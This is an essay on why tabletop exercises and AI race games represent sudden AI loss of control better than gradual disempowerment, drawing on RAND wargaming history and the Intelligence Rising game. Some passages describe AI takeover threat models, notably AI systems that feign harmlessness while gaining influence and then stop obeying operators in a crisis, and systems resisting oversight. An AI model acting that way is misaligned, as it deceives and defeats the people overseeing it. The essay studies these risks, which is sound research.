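# AI futures that tabletop exercises struggle to represent

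## Tabletop exercises and the two speeds of losing control

People could lose control of artificial intelligence quickly or slowly. In the quick case, an AI system that no longer obeys its operators attacks a country's power grid, and everyone knows about it within hours. In the slow case, firms and ministries hand more work to AI systems each year, for reasons that make sense at the time, until nobody can take the work back. Several researchers think this could end just as badly. Governments, research groups and companies often rehearse dangerous futures with tabletop exercises, facilitated discussion games in which players in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario. The grid attack is an obvious subject for such a game, but the slow handover is an awkward one because there is no particular day when anyone has to make a decision.

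### The parts of a tabletop exercise

Suppose a government wants to rehearse the attack. It invites eight people for an afternoon and gives each a role, such as prime minister, energy minister, grid manager or head of the company that built the AI system. Someone may play the AI system itself. A role with a player is a seat, and the player can take actions. If nobody plays the trade unions, the unions do nothing unless the facilitator thinks of them.

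The facilitator starts with an inject, an event or piece of news that the organisers introduce during play. The players hear that the control software in two regions stopped accepting commands at six this morning. They argue for twenty minutes, and then each states an action. The energy minister sends engineers to disconnect the software by hand, while the head of the company asks for a day to investigate. The next step is adjudication, the ruling on what these actions cause. Some games rely on the facilitator's judgement, while others use written rules, or dice and a table of odds. Here the facilitator rules that the engineers succeed in one region and fail in the other.

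That ends the first turn, a round of play in which players choose actions and learn the results. The second might open six hours later in simulated time, the time that passes in the scenario rather than at the table. Designers choose how much simulated time each turn covers. It may be ten minutes of a missile alert or two years of an arms race, and either may take half an hour to play.

### What counts as losing control

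In a sudden loss of control, humans lose control of AI through an identifiable event or a short series of events. In a slow loss of control, human influence shrinks through many small changes, none of which is decisive. Writers also call the slow kind gradual disempowerment or accumulative risk.

Official definitions lean towards sudden loss of control, though they do not rule out the slow kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, some nominated by governments and international bodies, is about the closest thing the field has to an agreed reference. Its definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, covers general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition does not mention speed, but the report's risk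 categories fit sudden loss better. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the report places possible loss of control among malfunctions, next to unreliability, and effects on jobs and human autonomy among systemic risks. Much of what happens in a slow loss of control is therefore classed as systemic risk rather than as loss of control.

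The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models defines the risk more narrowly still, as humans no longer being able to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). But a slow loss of control could run its whole course while every owner still had a working off switch, because none could accept the consequences of using it. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". The paper notes that, read literally, the concept already covers a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails, and instead treats loss of control as a matter of degree, in both severity and time.

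*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition better suited to slow loss of control, in which control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to choose and change goals; have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way; and have subordinates, human or mechanical, whose own goals fit the larger one. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an agency that learns about an AI system only from reports the system writes has a damaged loop, even if the system is perfectly docile.

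Delegation is not dangerous in itself. People constantly delegate to accountants and autopilots, and they can still change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the threshold for danger at the permanent loss of that ability. Humans might then remain numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to change the arrangements they live under.

### Speed and conduct

This literature uses two pairs of terms. One pair, active and passive loss of control, concerns how the AI systems behave. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), summarising the International AI Safety Report, describes active loss of control as AI systems behaving in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the systems' judgement. The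 paper assesses only AI systems that seek power, on the ground that a system which resists correction is much harder to recover from. That choice is defensible, but it means the paper provides no empirical assessment of passive loss of control, the slower kind.

The other pair concerns the route to catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently cripples it, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. For the long-standing decisive view, she quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". She illustrates the accumulative view with a story set in 2040, when manipulation, insecurity, surveillance,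 economic disruption and the erosion of rights have each grown for years and nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone. Society could have absorbed any one of these problems, but it can no longer absorb them all together. She compares this build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but significant in total.

Her catastrophe still happens at a particular time, though, because something has to trigger the collapse. Other accounts of slow loss of control don't end in a collapse, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to base a tabletop exercise on one.

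Both active and passive loss of control can happen slowly or suddenly. An AI system could gather influence lawfully over a decade, and a ministry could discover in one bad week that it had delegated everything. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is an early statement of the problem that includes both speeds. Christiano wrote it to replace the picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. He calls its two parts "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

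The whimper starts because machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that someone can measure over short periods, such as fewer reported crimes, than at pursuing what those measures stand for, such as less crime. The gap between the two widens as AI systems take over more of the work. Police departments drive complaints down by hiding failures, and investors own shares in profitable companies whose conduct they no longer influence. People notice and fix some of these problems, until the fixes also become too complicated for unaided human reasoning. Christiano writes that there may never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

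The bang concerns AI systems that have come to seek influence. For years they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society unable to recover if many automated systems fail at once, and the AI systems stop cooperating. Christiano adds a quieter variant, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. In both variants the visible crisis depends on years of earlier delegation, so a game that opens on the morning of the ignored order starts very late in the process.

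### Why institutions might stop answering to people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for slow loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need humans. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and staff, and cultures need people to make them and pass them on. Voting and law also keep institutions responsive, but this need underlies both and gives ordinary people leverage they rarely have to think about.

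If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most of these jobs, each institution that replaces people gains by it, and each replacement slightly reduces people's leverage. The three domains then weaken one another. The version for a 2025 machine learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, says that a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to secure its citizens' representation. The same state gains new influence over culture, which makes it harder for citizens to organise, and a public that cannot organise will not pass laws to protect human work. None of this requires an AI system to rebel. The conference version adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough.

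People usually support the claim that states stay responsive because they need their citizens by pointing to countries that live on oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn their income from oil rents and so have less reason to look after their people, and it asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. The corrected comparison arguably supports the argument better, because it shows that people can be both comfortable and powerless. It is still a loose comparison, since Norway was a democracy before it found a great deal of oil and remained one afterward.

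### Four slow processes

Four strands of this story recur in discussions of AI futures, and they differ in who does the acting.

Economic delegation happens through the decisions of managers, investors and customers. A company lets an AI system draft contracts, then negotiate them, then choose the suppliers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants and only later with AI systems that work alone, so the early steps will look like ordinary gains in productivity. Estimates of how long this takes are guesses, ranging from about a decade, in Kasirzadeh's story, to several. No single contract hands over control, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the lack of a single agent or event behind the change as a defining feature of gradual loss of control. But the change does become harder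 to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees, and said that almost everyone doing anything in that world, by then mostly machines, would oppose undoing the change.

The actors are harder to identify in cultural drift. Platform companies tune what people see, and hundreds of millions of users decide every day what to watch and whom or what to confide in. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the entry point for the whole spiral because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It asserts that recommendation algorithms radicalised political discourse and shifted elections within a decade of their deployment. The paper supports this large claim with only one source, from 2014, and researchers still dispute how much the algorithms did by themselves. The time scale is still plausible,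 and so is the idea that cultural drift has no turning point. A conversation with a chatbot may leave one person with a distorted picture of the world, which *Who's in Charge?* counts as disempowerment of that person in that situation, but changing a culture takes a great many such conversations, and nobody decides how many take place.

Bureaucratic inertia consists largely of what officials and ministers leave undone. An office adopts an AI system to process applications, rebuilds its procedures around it and does not replace the staff who knew the old method. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes governments that keep turning to visible emergencies while neglecting a slower loss of control. It imagines a thirty-year decline in which elections still take place, but representatives ratify recommendations they cannot understand. Drawing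 on the history of technology, Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that sunk costs and routine make such arrangements hard to reverse. However, lock-in sometimes happens through a formal decision on a known date. In one of his examples, an Act of Parliament ended Britain's contest over the width of railway tracks in 1846.

Public opinion differs from the other three because it can slow them as well as speed them up. Its actors are everyone who holds a view and the journalists, companies and campaigners who try to shape it. It can shift within months or take a generation. An election records opinion on a given day but does not produce it. Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whatever its measured effects, just as depositors who think a bank is failing can make it fail. In 2019, Christiano forecast that the public would have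 a vague sense that something had gone wrong and that movements for reform would be poorly targeted. He expected educated people to disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, since most of them really would be getting richer.

### Would aligned AI or ordinary politics correct the drift?

Many people who take sudden loss of control seriously doubt that it could happen slowly. Their main objection is that the slow scenario requires AI systems to fail their owners in some way it doesn't explain. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, a user can ask what is going to happen and, if the answer is bad, ask what to do about it. Commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that even a company run entirely by AI systems would still have shareholders who receive its profits. A few owners might end up with nearly everything, which would be dreadful, but some humans would still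 hold power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that aligned AI might make better decisions than selfish and narrow-minded people do, so refusing to hand over control could be the mistake, and that society could in any case deal with problems as they appear.

One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even fully aligned personal representatives would not necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour. For example, ten rival firms might each have an honest AI adviser that correctly warns that any firm keeping its human managers will lose to the other nine. All ten would follow good advice and replace their managers, though none of them wanted that outcome. Another reply, from the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people's wishes conflict with one another. An assistant that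 respects someone's wish not to cause trouble is following instructions, even if that person regrets the outcome twenty years later.

These replies show that alignment might not be enough, but not that it would fail, since honest advisers could also help the ten firms negotiate an agreement. The sceptics asked for a more specific story, in which every step is plausible and AI systems end up with power instead of shareholders or dictators. The request is fair, and a game designer has to make the same request. Without such a story, estimates of how likely slow loss of control is are hard to compare. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about 40% to disempowerment or extreme concentration of power, against 10% for direct takeover by a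 scheming AI. The estimates differ partly because the 40% includes the concentration of power that the other guess counts separately.

A simpler objection is that people can respond politically. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal that would let AI agents operate through a kind of corporation, states that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Jedlička criticises the method of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues on similar grounds. He argues that they describe feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that makes them better, as if societies would not organise against their own decline. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers won rules on AI through a strike in 2023.

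Defenders of the slow account reply that a vote has little effect once the real choices are made in systems that voters and ministers cannot follow. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolt. Jedlička's own cases suggest that resistance is likely but leave its outcome open, since he grants that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The British Crown is a fair precedent for both sides. It lost nearly all its power while official documents kept its name, but the loss took centuries and involved a civil war, the beheading of one king and the deposition of another. If humans lost control to AI in a similar way, the slow account would include many strikes, elections and riots. A designer could include these in an exercise because they happen on particular dates and involve people whom players could represent.

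## How turns, seats and rulings favour events over trends

An afternoon's game can include strikes, elections and riots, but the years of delegation between them are harder to play. People who run games faced this difficulty long before there were games about AI. By 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, had played three games about imaginary crises in Europe between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) give an unusually frank account of what went wrong. They separate behaviour that the structure of a game dictates from behaviour that has a counterpart in the real world. A format effect is a pattern in the results that comes from the game's design rather than from the world it depicts. Tabletop exercises have six features that could each produce a format effect, and all six make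 slow change harder to represent.

### The clock at the table

Players think and argue at ordinary speed, whatever the scenario. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) accept that a facilitator can speed up the clock or jump ahead, but hold that decisions still happen in real time, "for the simple reason that humans can live and act only in real time". When a facilitator announces that a year has passed, the players have had only a short break, and they return with the same habits and loyalties.

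Limited playing time also limits the number of turns. Jones (1985) expects three or four in *On Free-Form Gaming*, which draws on thirty years of running such games, including the three European ones, whose procedures he designed. Each turn takes the players three or four hours and the control group, which adjudicates, about as long again. Between turns the control group moves the simulated clock forward by minutes, hours or days, so a whole game may cover no more than a week or two. In Dark Winter, a 2001 game that Perla and McGrady discuss, former officials responded to a simulated smallpox outbreak. The game took two days to play and covered about three weeks of simulated time.

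Designers could make each turn longer, but Jones advises the control group never to skip a situation in which a team might have wanted to change course. In RAND's second European game, each team wrote plans for a period that the control group had fixed, and the control group then worked out what followed. Teams likewise objected whenever the calendar moved more than a little, because in a real crisis they would have revised their plans as news came in. The objection is sensible for a crisis but has less force for a decade of delegation, though it still applies because a minister can change a policy on AI in any year.

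The length of time a game covers affects how much of a gradual trend its players see. Suppose that in every quarter, people hand over to AI systems 5% of the decisions that humans still make. After 40 quarters, or ten years, the human share is 0.95^40, about 13%. A game of eight quarterly turns stops after two years, when the share is still 66%. In a crisis game that covers one week, the share falls by about 0.4%, too little for players to notice or for a facilitator to mention. Only the longest of these periods shows humans losing most of their say, though the 5% is invented and a real rate would not stay constant for a decade.

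### Who gets a seat

Jones thinks a control group can handle at most four teams, because each extra team adds interactions to rule on and papers to write while everyone else waits. He also finds that some people hardly contribute once a team reaches twenty. A few dozen players therefore have to represent everybody, including all the participants in a market.

In RAND's games the teams played the main adversaries, and the control group played nearly everyone else, including most allies and the public. Averch and Lavin write that domestic and world opinion is "impossible to simulate adequately". The control group's best tactic was to report that opinion was divided, or that other countries were waiting to see what happened. This kept the game moving, but Averch and Lavin admit that it suppressed effects that would have mattered in a real crisis.

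Giving the missing group a seat creates a different problem, because one player then decides for the whole group. If one player represents "the private sector" in a game about delegation, that player can decide to stop replacing managers with AI systems, and every firm in the country stops at once. No real person could do this. The single seat removes the rivalry between firms that drives delegation in the slow account. Three or four seats for competing firms would restore at least some of that rivalry, but a public of fifty million people is harder to divide into a few seats.

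Tabletop exercises also struggle to represent large organisations. Averch and Lavin note that decisions in a game rarely meet the "resistance, undercutting, diversion, obfuscation" that even a president's orders can face. Jones thinks no small group can reproduce what goes on inside a large institution, and he advises against using such games to study staff procedures.

He did see one kind of institutional behaviour appear readily. When a game had a separate advisory team for the armed forces, its advice came to resemble that of the real Joint Chiefs of Staff, and advisory teams formed different views of a crisis even when they received identical information. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that across 43 plays of one AI game, government policy was typically slow and reactive. Players can thus reproduce an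 institution's biases and some of its slowness. An office that loses its competence over several years is much harder to reproduce, because the same people play the same roles all day.

### Where the actions go

Averch and Lavin found that the structure of their second game exaggerated the teams' narrow focus on the time and place of the crisis. They attributed this partly to time pressure. A small team also lacked expertise in many fields, so it had little incentive to try unfamiliar moves. And players felt that international actions with "diffuse and delayed effects" would make no difference to the game.

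In a second invented example, players have two actions per turn. Two new crises arrive each turn, and each does 10 points of damage unless someone spends an action on it. A slow drift does 1 point of damage in turn one, 2 in turn two, and so on. In an eight-turn game, players who rank problems by immediate damage spend both actions on the crises every turn. They prevent 160 points of damage while the drift does 36, so they may be satisfied with the result. If nobody touched the drift for 40 turns, it would do 820 points of damage.

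Those players were right if an action against the drift prevents only the current turn's loss, because the drift doesn't make them lose more points than a crisis would until turn eleven, after the game has ended. But if a single action ends the drift for good, they were wrong from turn one, when they could have given up 10 points to save 36.

Suppose instead that ending the drift takes one action a turn for five turns, which is closer to how people reform an institution. The players must ignore five crises to do this, which loses them 50 points. In an eight-turn game they save only the 21 points they would have lost to the drift in turns six to eight, so good players will leave the drift alone. Over 40 turns, the same effort saves 805 points. A short game can therefore reward a choice that would ruin a government with decades ahead of it.

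The example also assumes that the designer introduces just enough new crises to use up the available actions. With one crisis a turn, players would have an action left for the drift from the start. But designers tend to fill the time. Jones tells the control group to keep giving each team fresh, relevant problems, preferably dilemmas. If a team has no problem, he suggests that it take a recess or spend the turn planning for its opponent's possible moves.

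Crowding can be realistic, since governments neglect slow problems too. Averch and Lavin point out that compressed time and narrow focus are often as typical of real crises as of simulated ones. But they add in a footnote that while President Kennedy was focused on the missiles in Cuba in 1962, other officials, whose job was to watch other regions, dealt with the crisis between China and India. A game with five players to a team has nobody to spare for such work.

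### What an umpire can rule on

The control group rules on actions that players declare. If the energy minister sends engineers to a substation, the control group can estimate whether they arrive in time. No player declares that citizens will trust their newspapers a little less this year, so nothing prompts a ruling on it. A player may remark that the ministry could no longer manage without its AI system, but Rubel (2006) would not treat the remark as a result. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel, who chaired the gaming department at the US Naval War College, holds that an event whose only data are what participants said was not truly a game.

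An umpire would have little evidence for a ruling on trust. Military designers can build a table of outcomes for missiles fired at ships because they know a fair amount about missiles. Rubel calls the effects of strategy on populations and national leaders "highly problematic" to assess, and doubly hard in games about an uncertain future. There is no agreed estimate of how strongly or how fast the feedback described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would work. Rubel also rejects using dice to fill the gap, since nobody learns anything from a lucky throw about the part of reality that the designers failed to model.

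The umpire could invent a rate, such as the 5% a quarter used earlier, and put it into a computer model. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, warn that people often accept a model's ruling without question, whereas they can debate a human umpire's reasons. They are concerned with models of combat, where the physics is at least partly known. A model of cultural drift would rest on weaker evidence but its output would look just as precise, making it the sort of product that the journal's abstract of Rubel's article calls "valid-looking garbage".

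A subject can suit games even without an agreed model. Rubel, borrowing from the analyst John Hanley, describes war games as a loosely structured tool for loosely structured problems. If researchers had a reliable model of culture, they could run it instead of a game. To handle the problem of foreign leaders, Rubel suggests writing down assumptions about their character, ruling strictly within those assumptions, and then playing again with different ones. A designer could treat the speed of delegation the same way, playing once with a slow rate and once with a fast one. Such games would show how people respond to a given speed of change, but not what the actual speed is.

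### The background that stays put

If nobody mentions a condition, it usually stays as it was at the start. A scenario set in 2036 tends to have the parliaments, newspapers and civil servants of 2026, with more powerful AI. Jones recommended something like this in 1964, in an exchange with two RAND colleagues that RAND reissued as Levine, Schelling and Jones (1991), *Crisis games 27 years later*. He argued that designers could make a perfectly plausible scenario three or four years ahead by starting from today's newspapers and "interjecting only tomorrow's equipment". His examples were quarrels that seemed likely to last, such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, which Turkey invaded ten years later. International rivalries often last for several years. The method suits AI much less well, because AI may change newspapers and the other institutions that the scenario carries over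 from the present.

By 1985 Jones advised setting scenarios between six months and two years ahead, because more distant problems feel remote from what players know and care about. Designers have other good reasons to leave the background alone. Rubel wants them to omit anything not clearly connected to the game's purpose, because extra detail hides what the game could teach. Jones warns that players stop taking the problem seriously once they feel the control group is manipulating them. He adds that they are more likely to find a development plausible if it resembles one they have already considered.

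Suppose a facilitator announces in turn three that half the ministry's staff can no longer process an application without AI. The players could reasonably complain that she made this up, since they never chose it and may never have discussed it. They are less likely to object to a crisis inject, which is just as much her invention, because they expect crises in an exercise but not a loss of staff skills between turns.

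Designers can reduce the surprise by adding a track, a number that represents a background condition, such as public trust, and changes between turns. Players can then see the condition change from the start. But the track competes for their attention with everything else in the game. In *Wargame Pathologies*, a study of how professional military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) observe that models channel play towards the aspects they handle well. If a game has detailed rules for computer chips and one vague number for trust, players will probably spend the day on chips.

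Some omissions come more from embarrassment than from method. Perla and McGrady use "sanitary fantasy" for games in which nothing goes wrong that would reflect badly on the people in the room. Their examples of what gets left out include contractors who overspend and colleagues who put their own agendas before the organisation. An agency that has gradually stopped understanding its own work would be another, especially if it is paying for the game.

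### The need for an ending

Rubel observes that players are more aggressive in games than they would be in life, partly because every game has a defined end and players have no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move. The same reasoning applies to slow harms, since damage that would appear after the final turn doesn't affect the players. They know roughly when that turn will come, even if the facilitator keeps the number of turns secret, because they know when they have to leave. Jones noticed a related effect in very short games, where a team with only one move may choose differently from a team that must live with the results. One of the failure modes that Weuve and colleagues list is a scenario that ends too early to explore the consequences of the players' actions.

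An ending also invites a climax. Perla and McGrady think games change people because players build a story together and feel responsible for it. They describe how Sam Nunn, a former senator who played the US president in Dark Winter, later told Congress about weeks of "simulated shock, stress, and horror". They also think the game was wrong to assume that each smallpox case would infect ten more people, which made the epidemic virtually unstoppable. They suggest that one or two cases and a sense of approaching doom could have put similar stress on the players. But that is still a story about a threat drawing nearer, and it would be hard to get the same effect from a health service that gets slightly worse every year.

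*A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction* (DeWeerd, 1974) describes how scenario writers often start with the crisis they want and work backwards, filling in events that could have led to it. DeWeerd wrote the scenarios for two of RAND's three European games. Slow change appears in such scenarios only as background reading about what happened before the game begins. Players inherit a ministry that has already delegated its work to AI, for example, and never face the decisions to delegate it. This is purely a habit, since the same facilitator could open the game ten years earlier with the same people in the same room.

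### Whether turns themselves are to blame

Games that move in steps can mostly represent continuous trends well, as the delegation example shows. Eight turns of five quarters each would cover the same ten years. With the same 5% fall each quarter, the human share at the end of each turn is 77%, 60%, 46%, 36%, 28%, 21%, 17% and 13%, which matches the original curve at those points. Players also see the share fall by more than a fifth every turn, which is much easier to notice than any change the people living through those years would see in a week.

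Commercial strategy games are even better evidence because people actually play them. In Sid Meier's *Civilization*, players lead a people from the first towns to the space age in a few hundred turns, and each early turn covers decades. Populations grow and borders expand without anyone declaring an action. Turns alone therefore cannot explain why tabletop exercises leave out slow change.

These games avoid the other difficulties in ways that a ministry might not accept. The computer updates culture and income using formulas the designers made up, which players accept because they want entertainment. Each player is also an immortal ruler whom every citizen obeys, so a whole society still acts with a single will. *Civilization* shows that people will happily play through centuries, but it is much weaker evidence that they could play a society that nobody controls.

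Long turns can also make players miss the chance to intervene. A regulator who intends to act once the human share falls below 70% would act after seven quarters if she saw quarterly figures. With turns of five quarters, she first sees a figure below 70% after ten quarters, when the share is already 60%. The delay matters little if she can still reverse the change, but if the point of no return came in between, she has missed a chance that a real regulator would have had. Jones wanted to avoid this by not skipping decisions. With hundreds of turns, a designer could make each turn short enough for decisions and the game long enough to show the trend, but a game of four or eight turns can cover a decade only by skipping most of the moments at which someone might have intervened.

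Having few turns is therefore inherent to the format, at least when the players are busy people who can spare only a day or two. So are the small number of seats and the need for somebody to decide the effects of players' actions. Designers have much more freedom to choose how many crises occur, whether background conditions change, how much simulated time a turn covers and where the story begins.

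Many of the usual design choices suited the problems that the early games addressed. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) explains that a Cold War confrontation had two adversaries who mattered far more than anyone else, very high stakes, little time, and national leaders who bypassed the normal policy process. Each of these features makes a game easier to run, but a slow loss of control shares only the high stakes. The format was never limited to such crises, however. Jones mentions a game that projected the political and social consequences of building a polluting plant in a city, though the decision to build still gave the players something definite to argue about.

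### What Levine and Schelling disagreed about

The 1964 exchange at RAND was about crises, but it bears on which slow processes are worth playing. Robert Levine, who had taken part in RAND's games, doubted that they produced useful hypotheses. He called the scenarios "ersatz history" and the players "ersatz people", unlike those they represented. He feared that once people had played one plausible scenario, it would seem more probable to them than all the scenarios they had not played. He also thought there was a substantial chance that readers would treat anything phrased like a policy conclusion as a confirmed one.

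His point about ersatz people is stronger for slow loss of control than it was for Berlin. An American analyst in 1964 could make a fair attempt at playing an American president. A player today representing a 2036 official has to imagine someone who may never have drafted a policy without an AI system and doesn't miss the ability. If the slow account is right, the change in people like that official is a large part of what goes wrong, and the player hasn't gone through it.

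Thomas Schelling, who had developed this form of game at RAND in the 1950s, defended games on fairly narrow grounds. He held that a game needs "at least two separate decision centers", neither of which knows everything the other is planning. People in that position misread each other, bargain, bluff and give way, and Schelling argued that neither one person nor a team working together can produce this behaviour alone.

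Schelling's defence of games covers some slow processes but not others. Firms racing to replace their managers decide separately while guessing at one another's intentions, so a game might show how they reach a result none of them wanted. Cultural drift involves hundreds of millions of people, but hardly any of them bargain with each other about it, so his main reason for holding a game mostly doesn't apply to it. A simulation or an essay might do as well.

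Writing from outside the military, Parson (1996) considered four uses of simulation games in *What Can You Learn from a Game?* and thought they had so far been most valuable for provoking creativity and insight. He judged them poor as experiments because complex games are hard to repeat under controlled conditions. He was also sceptical of using them to instruct decision makers, because this presumes that the designers have built in some important and lasting truth that the participants don't already know.

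An exercise meant to teach ministers that delegation grows gradually, without their noticing, would have that problem. If the rules remove 5% of human decisions every quarter, the ministers will watch humans lose control and learn what the designer believed. Parson saw more promise in using exercises to combine technical knowledge of a problem with knowledge of its politics and economics, which few people had tried. An economist, a civil servant and an engineer who argued about whether 5% was a sensible figure might learn more from the argument than from the game. Parson considered a critical discussion after play essential because it lets participants challenge the design.

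Schelling also made an argument for games that applies even where nobody is bargaining. He compared a designer to someone who has drawn a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because he cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to somebody else. Researchers who have spent years on gradual disempowerment are in the same position. They can write a scenario in which humans gradually lose influence over ten years, but they need players who have not been told the theme to find out whether anyone in the scenario would notice.

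## Multi-year AI race games: what their rules include and what happened in play

Games that cover several years should have more room for slow change than games that cover a week. Since 2017 people have built several such games about AI, mostly about a race to develop very powerful systems. Nobody told the players to look for a slow loss of control, so they could miss it even if the game allowed for it. The designers may also have left slow change out altogether.

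### Two actions for two years

Intelligence Rising, the best documented of these games, began as role-play with hardly any rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events, at which players mostly picked their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. A game had four to eight turns, each covering one or two years, so it could span up to sixteen years.

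The background also changed during these games. In one of them, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator's last update described the world of 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. Someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people, and 10,000 settlers were about to leave China for Mars. The game included slow change only through the facilitator's narration, and none of the players' characters was unemployed.

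The designers added structure from 2019. In the version that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team takes two policy actions, which the players describe in their own words, such as subsidising chip factories or bribing a rival's researchers. The designers set the limit at two to make attention scarce. Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances make others possible.

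Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (armed force), cyber power and budget. Teams choose their actions without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then rules on all the actions at once, using the scores, personal judgement and dice. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, a five or a six counts as a success, which gives each die a one in three chance.

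A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years, so a game of four to six turns covers eight to twelve years. In that time the four teams take between 32 and 48 policy actions altogether, far fewer than a large government would take over the same period. Adding turns would be hard because a full game already takes four or five hours. The game is also hard to shorten. Gruetzemacher says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the team has spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work".

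Under the rules in the slides, a team wins if it safely develops AGI, or a collection of specialised AI services that can do the same work. It also wins if it leads the others by three points on one of its scores for a full turn. Everybody loses if a shared score for global stability reaches zero, or if someone develops the most advanced AI without enough safety work. Slow loss of control does not trigger either kind of defeat. If firms and ministries handed all their work to well-behaved AI systems while stability stayed high, the facilitator would still declare a winner.

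Intelligence Rising also ends at about the time AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as that happens, and the decades in which a parliament might come to ratify whatever its advisers recommend would all fall after the last turn. Avin and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem in 2020, writing that they had concentrated on powerful actors rather than on marginalised ones, or on viewpoints that bring out "systemic and emergent drivers".

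The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they really expected, partly to persuade players that it might surprise them and partly for drama. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add a practical reason. With fast progress, the most advanced AI arrives while today's rivalries still make sense, and the designers doubted that anyone could realistically play the politics of 2050 or 2100. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than to their own forecasts, so a choice they made partly for convenience now looks like good judgement. But the fast pace still leaves institutions only a few turns to change before the game ends.

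### Spies, races and last-minute attacks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. Most had eight to twelve players. The clients included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

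The findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, and did so for 17 games. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games to jog their memory. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, such as which storylines kept recurring, and together they sorted the answers into groups. This is a sensible way to collect impressions, but it produces few counts, so most of the findings are stated in terms like "often" and "in quite a few games".

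Espionage was one of the most common events. Governments and companies stole each other's research, and victims often discovered near the end that years of successful work might count for nothing. When research was public, technology companies almost always raced. Armed force rarely mattered much until late in the game, when the side that was behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computer chips led China to use force against Taiwan, and a few games reached nuclear war. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to wait.

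The rules explain some of this. A team that waits may lose to one that doesn't, and a team that is about to lose has no future turns to protect. Rubel's point that players have no tomorrow applies especially when the final turn decides who controls such a powerful technology. Real leaders might feel some of the same temptation, but they would have to live in a country hit by their opponent's retaliation.

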